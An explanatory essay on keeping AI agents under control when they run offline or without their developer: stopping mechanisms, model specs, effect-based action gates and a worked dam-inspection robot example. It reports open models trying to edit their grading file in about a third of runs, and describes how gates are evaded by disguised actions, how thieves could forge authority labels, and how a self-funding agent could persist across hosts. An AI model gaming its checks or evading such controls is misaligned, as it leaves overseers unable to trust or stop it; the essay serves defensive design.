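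The choice between hosting and publishing can be put in terms of the value of correction, C − F, where C is the best result with a command link and F the best without one. If openness brings an extra benefit B, publishing is better only if

B > C − F.

In the earlier example with a built-in check, correction was worth 4.5, so openness would have to add more than that. Better filtering or a reliable worst-case test raises F, which lowers this threshold. The threshold is already low for small models that can do little harm, and most open-weight models are probably in this group.

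The earlier argument for delaying an irreversible release suggests that a developer unsure whether to publish a model's weights should host the model first. The case for waiting weakens if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, because people who want to use that capability for harm will already have it. Even then, the developer may still learn about faults specific to its own model by hosting it.

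## AI agents that run without a connection to their makers

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, without asking its developer. Ordinary hardware is often enough. Agent Community's *Capability Peaks, Infrastructure Builds* (2026) describes open models such as Holo3.1 operating a computer locally on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote in early November about running Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion weights, on a laptop.

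An agent with no connection to its developer may still have full internet access, but the developer cannot observe or stop it. Some of these agents also lose contact with their users.

### Who can still stop the agent

| Agent | Developer | User | Anyone else | What ends it if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open model on a private machine | No | Yes, at the machine | Rarely | The end of the task, or a power cut |
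| Robot or vehicle with no signal | Not until contact returns | Not until contact returns | People nearby, if they can reach it safely | A flat battery |
| Agent on rented computers with its own money | No, if it runs an open model | Yes, if the user still controls the account | The host, if it knows what it is hosting | Running out of money |
| Stolen model | No | Only the thief | The host, if the thief rents computers | Nothing that the thief cannot remove |

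An agent running on a private machine is the simplest case because its user can switch it off, but this helps only if the user is paying attention. Someone who starts an agent on Friday evening and goes away for the weekend could stop it, but won't notice any reason to.

A robot that drives out of radio range is harder for its user to stop, but a stranger nearby may be able to stop it more easily by pressing its emergency button, if it has one. The robot will also stop on its own when its battery runs out, though this may happen in a bad place, as it did with some of Waymo's vehicles.

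An agent that pays for its own computing has a different passive limit. If it starts with M dollars, pays c dollars a day and earns e dollars a day, it can run for

M/(c − e) days.

An agent with $600 and a bill of $20 a day can run for 30 days. If it earns $15 a day, it can run for 120 days, and at $20 a day it can run indefinitely. A user who relies on money as a limit therefore has to keep the agent from earning any. If the agent runs on a rented server, the hosting company can end the rental as soon as it learns of a problem. On a decentralised network, where many people lend out their computers, the agent may keep copies with several of them. If ten hosts each have a 90% chance of removing their copy, and they act independently, the chance that all ten copies are removed is about 35%.

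A stolen model can be more dangerous than a published one, because developers keep their most capable models private. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for a model at this level. If somebody copied the weights, the copy would not include any safeguard that runs as a separate program on OpenAI's servers.

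### What developers tell their models to do

Developers can at least train a model beforehand for when they can no longer reach it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, requires an agent and its user to agree on a clear scope of autonomy. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause and ask. For a business trip to London, for example, the agent might propose a $4,000 budget, a list of bookings and a 24-hour deadline, then wait for the user to agree.

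OpenAI suggests recording each scope in a fixed format, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, so that software can enforce it. OpenAI also requires every scope to have a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the agent must stop work and wait for the user to agree to a new scope. The agent may not hack, deceive, acquire resources, modify itself or start further agents unless its instructions explicitly authorise it to. If it delegates work, the other agents must keep to the same scope and obey any later order to stop.

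A scope with a shutdown timer is a lease, so it still expires when the agent is offline. But an agent that cannot finish a task within its scope is supposed to notify the user and request a wider one. An offline agent cannot do this, so it can only leave that part of the task undone. Its user therefore has to settle more questions beforehand, which makes the scope longer and harder to check.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They treat the level as something designers can choose separately from the agent's abilities. Losing contact can override that choice, because an agent designed to wait for approval then has nobody to approve its actions. If it acts anyway, its user cannot observe it until later.

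OpenAI has since reorganised the Model Spec around five values and put more weight on good judgement in situations the instructions do not address (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 29 October 2026). It also added a principle of cooperating with human monitoring, correction and shutdown, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

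Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, which distinguishes three kinds of "principals" whom Claude serves: Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and the end users. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has compromised this chain of authority, for example by stealing the model's weights, Anthropic wants it to stop helping and become passive.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ somewhat in how much they leave to the model's judgement. Anthropic bases its constitution on practical judgement rather than rigid rules (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), though it sets a few absolute prohibitions. OpenAI gives each instruction a level of authority, and users and developers cannot override the top-level ones. If two of those conflict, OpenAI wants the model to default to inaction.

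Prohibitions suit an offline agent in one respect, because the agent can obey all of them at once by doing nothing. But doing nothing can be dangerous when an agent is driving a car or has just opened a valve. For an agent that controls machinery, makers need to define "doing nothing" as a physical state, such as parked with the brakes on, and give the agent a way to reach it.

### Whether a model can tell that its authority is broken

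A model learns about its current situation only from the data that a program feeds it. The program also labels each message with its source. OpenAI's chain of command depends on these labels because it ranks messages from the company above those from the user and gives text from a web page no authority. Whoever runs the program chooses the labels, so someone who stole the model could label any order as coming from OpenAI. Rules trained into the model would still outrank that order until the thief removed them by fine-tuning.

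A careful thief would imitate the developer's usual instructions and leave the model no sign that it had been stolen. A saboteur would plant false signs of theft to make an honest user's agent go passive. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz lists claims of authority among the questions the constitution leaves open.

Even without deception, most apparent signs of theft would be false alarms. Suppose one conversation in a million involves a stolen copy, and signs of theft appear in 90% of those conversations. Suppose they also appear in one ordinary conversation in 1,000, because people test models, write fiction and play pranks. Then only about one in 1,100 conversations with such signs involves a real theft. This is why it makes sense for Anthropic to require strong evidence, but a higher standard also makes it easier for a thief to avoid detection.

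Digital signatures on orders protect an honest owner's agent from outsiders, but not from the owner, who can replace the program that checks them.

OpenAI tested how closely its models follow its Model Spec, using scenarios drawn from the whole document, and found overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The scores include matters such as tone, so they do not measure how often a model would run past its stopping time. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons for the shortfall. Two matter especially for an agent running on its own: training cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that lead it to act wrongly in new situations.

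Small failure rates also add up over a long task. If an agent takes 100 actions a day and keeps to its scope 99.9% of the time, the chance that it gets through 30 days without a single breach is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how closely their models follow their model specs and what they do to ensure it. For offline agents, the most useful figures would come from long tasks in which the connection fails, the deadline passes or somebody gives false orders. Such tests are more important because Anthropic found biased reasoning in its cybersecurity incidents, and a model that reasons this way might also explain away signs that it should stop.

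### Limits outside the model

Makers can put limits outside the model, where its judgement cannot affect them. When an agent books a flight, it sends a request to the airline's server, which decides whether to accept it. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that this division between client and server restrains software agents, arguably more strongly than the law restrains human agents. A bank can likewise refuse any payment above a set amount, regardless of the agent's reasoning.

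The user can combine several such limits. If the agent pays with a prepaid card holding $200, it can spend at most $200, but this does not prevent harmful actions that cost almost nothing, such as deleting files or sending insulting emails. To prevent those, the user has to restrict the agent's permissions, for example by letting it read a mailbox but not send from it. The user can also issue credentials that expire, so that all of this access ends on a set date.

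These limits also help when an offline agent reconnects. Suppose it has been out of contact for a month and has 200 emails waiting to be sent. If its credentials have expired, the mail server will reject them, and the user can read the drafts before issuing new ones. While the agent is offline, a server cannot restrict what it does to its own disk or with its own wheels. To limit those actions, makers need a separate program on the machine that checks each one before the agent can carry it out.

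Commercial agents already have checks of this kind. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer and face a separate check before they act. Users can add their own rules. OpenAI can still correct a faulty check because it serves the model behind these agents, whereas a check on an offline machine has to be right from the start.

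### Governed individuation

*Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design for agents that keep learning after release. Before the agent starts, its operator writes down its task, its forbidden actions and the most authority it may ever have. Software computes a digest of this text, a short string of characters that would almost certainly differ if anyone changed a word. The agent can then learn new skills, gain memories and even change its weights, while the text and its digest stay the same.

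Every action has to pass a gate, which judges it by its effects and ignores what the agent calls it. If E is the set of effects that the gate predicts and S the set that the operator permitted, the gate allows the action only if

E ⊆ S.

An agent might describe an edit as "update value" when the edit would change the file used to grade its work. A filter that checks the description allows this edit, whereas the gate checks which file the edit would change. The gate must also detect harmful combinations of actions. Reading a password and sending data over the network may each be acceptable, but doing both could leak the password, so the gate must treat that flow of information as a separate effect.

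Qin and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that the agent ever goes beyond its permitted scope:

P(any forbidden effect) ≤ v + g + h.

Here v is the chance that the gate wrongly predicts an action's effects during the run, g is the chance that something bypasses the gate, and h is the chance that somebody forges or swaps the operator's text. The gate passes an action only if all its predicted effects are permitted. So if an executed action has an effect that isn't permitted, either the prediction was wrong, the action bypassed the gate, or the gate used the wrong text. Adding the three chances gives the limit. The formula doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, because learning changes only which actions it proposes.

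The result depends on three assumptions. First, the parts of the agent that learn must be unable to write to the gate, the operator's text or the store of signatures. Second, the gate must predict effects reliably. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot be guaranteed in general for an agent that can run any program. Third, the gate and the software beneath it must be intact, which depends on who controls the machine. Qin and colleagues do not analyse attacks on the machine by its owner.

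The gate was tested on two small open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, which had to repair faulty programs while being told repeatedly that a check was still failing. Across all tasks, Mistral tried to edit the grading file in 27% of runs and Qwen in 31%. On the task where it tried most often, each model did so in all 12 runs. The gate stopped every attempt. It also seemed to help on one task, where Qwen found the proper repair in all 12 runs with the gate and in 9 of 12 without it. Neither model found the repair on the task where it tried most often to edit the file, with or without the gate.

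Qin and colleagues then attacked the gate with 32 disguised actions, such as reaching a forbidden file through an alias.

| What the gate examines | Disguised actions that got through |
|---|---|
| The action's name and stated purpose | 75% |
| Forbidden words in the action | 50% |
| The file that the action names | 25% |
| The file that the computer actually opens | 0% |

The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. By the rule of three, 32 independent failed attacks would rule out only success rates above about 9%. But the researchers tried the same eight disguises on four kinds of target, with the same results each time. Counting these as eight independent attacks raises the limit to about 31%. The tracing program also watched only files opened by the agent's own process. A capable agent might well start other programs, and Qin and colleagues note that the tracing program would need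 an extension to follow them.

Their design has another drawback for an offline agent, which can tighten its own limits without a signature but needs the operator's signature to loosen them. If the agent has a 2% chance each day of wrongly giving up a permission it needs, it has a 45% chance of doing so at least once in 30 days, and it cannot reverse the mistake until it regains contact. An offline agent should therefore propose tighter limits for its operator to review, or adopt them for only a day at a time.

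### Thirty days in a tunnel

Suppose a company uses a wheeled robot to inspect the drainage tunnel under a dam. No radio signal reaches the tunnel, so a crew leaves the robot there and returns 30 days later. An open-weight model on the robot plans each patrol and interprets the camera images. A separate controller operates the motors and acts as the gate, running a short program that the model cannot change.

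| Part of the design | Setting | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Photograph the walls and read 40 gauges once a day | The model |
| Place | 600 metres of mapped tunnel, at walking speed | The controller |
| Permissions | Wheels, lights, camera and its own storage, but no valves and no new software | The controller and the wiring |
| Budget | 30 patrols and a battery of 3,300 watt-hours | A permanent counter and the battery |
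| Expiry | 30 days or 30 patrols, whichever comes first | The controller |
| Fallback | Return to a marked bay, lock the wheels and light a beacon | The controller |
| Records | Every proposed action, the gate's decision, the time and the patrol number | The controller |

Each patrol uses 80 watt-hours and standby uses 20 a day, so the whole task takes 3,000. The remaining 300 keep the beacon lit for another 15 days if the crew is late. If the robot cannot reach its bay, the controller stops it near the wall.

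This gate is easier to build than the one Qin and colleagues tested, because the robot can do only a few things and the controller can directly measure most of their effects, such as the robot's position and speed. The wiring protects the valves even more reliably, because no cable connects the robot to them.

The controller adds to each log entry a digest of the one before. If somebody later changes an entry, the digests after it no longer match. *Governable Individuals* (2026) describes a similar gate for agents with bodies, and its design also keeps a signed record of the actions the gate allows. At 100 entries a day, the log takes very little space. Thirty days of photographs take about 75 gigabytes if the robot takes 500 a day at 5 megabytes each.

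Suppose contractors put up scaffolding on day 12 and start work. The controller stops the robot whenever its sensors detect something in its path. If the path stays blocked for ten minutes, the robot returns to its bay and records an incomplete patrol. Anyone in the tunnel can also stop the robot by pressing a button on its back. A vandal could do this too, but the company would lose only some photographs.

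Somebody might also replace a gauge with one that uses different units, and the robot would then record an alarming jump in pressure. Since it cannot touch the valves, the error stays in the log until a person reads it. The company might consider letting the robot close a valve in an emergency. Over the month, there might be a 1% chance of a serious leak, which the robot would catch 90% of the time, and a 3% chance that it would close the valve for no reason. In that case, letting it close the valve is worthwhile only if a leak does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a wrongful closure. That may well be true for a dam, but a simple pressure switch would probably do the job more reliably than a language model.

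The design does not protect against some changes. If flammable gas seeps into the tunnel, a spark from the motors could ignite it. A gas sensor wired to cut the power would prevent this, but only if the designers thought of gas. The robot also cannot learn that the company lost its contract on day 15 and no longer has any right to be there, though the expiry date limits the overstay to 15 days.

A wrong clock does limited damage. A cheap quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million will be out by about 52 seconds after 30 days, which hardly matters. A brief power fault is more dangerous because it can reset the clock to day zero and so renew the lease. The permanent counter protects against this by allowing only 30 patrols whatever the date. If the clock stops, the next day never arrives, so the robot stays in its bay. If the clock jumps forward a year, the lease expires early and the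 company loses some inspections. If the clock and the counter both fail and the robot patrols without a break, the battery runs flat after at most 41 patrols.

A hostile owner defeats nearly all of these measures. Someone who steals the robot can open the case, replace the controller, charge the battery and copy the weights. The proof's assumptions then no longer hold, and checking the digest will not reveal the change, because altered software can report the old digest. Asking the model test questions may not help either. Qin and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash with 24 multiple-choice questions about permitted and forbidden actions. Both models gave the approved answer every time, so the test could not have detected a swap between them.

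The company can still limit what a thief gains from taking the robot apart. It can choose a model no more capable than the inspection requires, so that the thief gets little beyond what is already free to download. The robot should carry no passwords for the company's other systems. The robot can also encrypt each photograph with a public key whose matching private key stays at the office, so the thief cannot read the encrypted files.

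The company itself could also be the hostile owner, if it wants to run the robot for longer than it agreed with the dam's operator. A lease inside the robot would not stop the company, because its engineers can reset the counter. The dam's operator needs a limit that it controls, such as the lock on the tunnel door or the power supply to a charging point.
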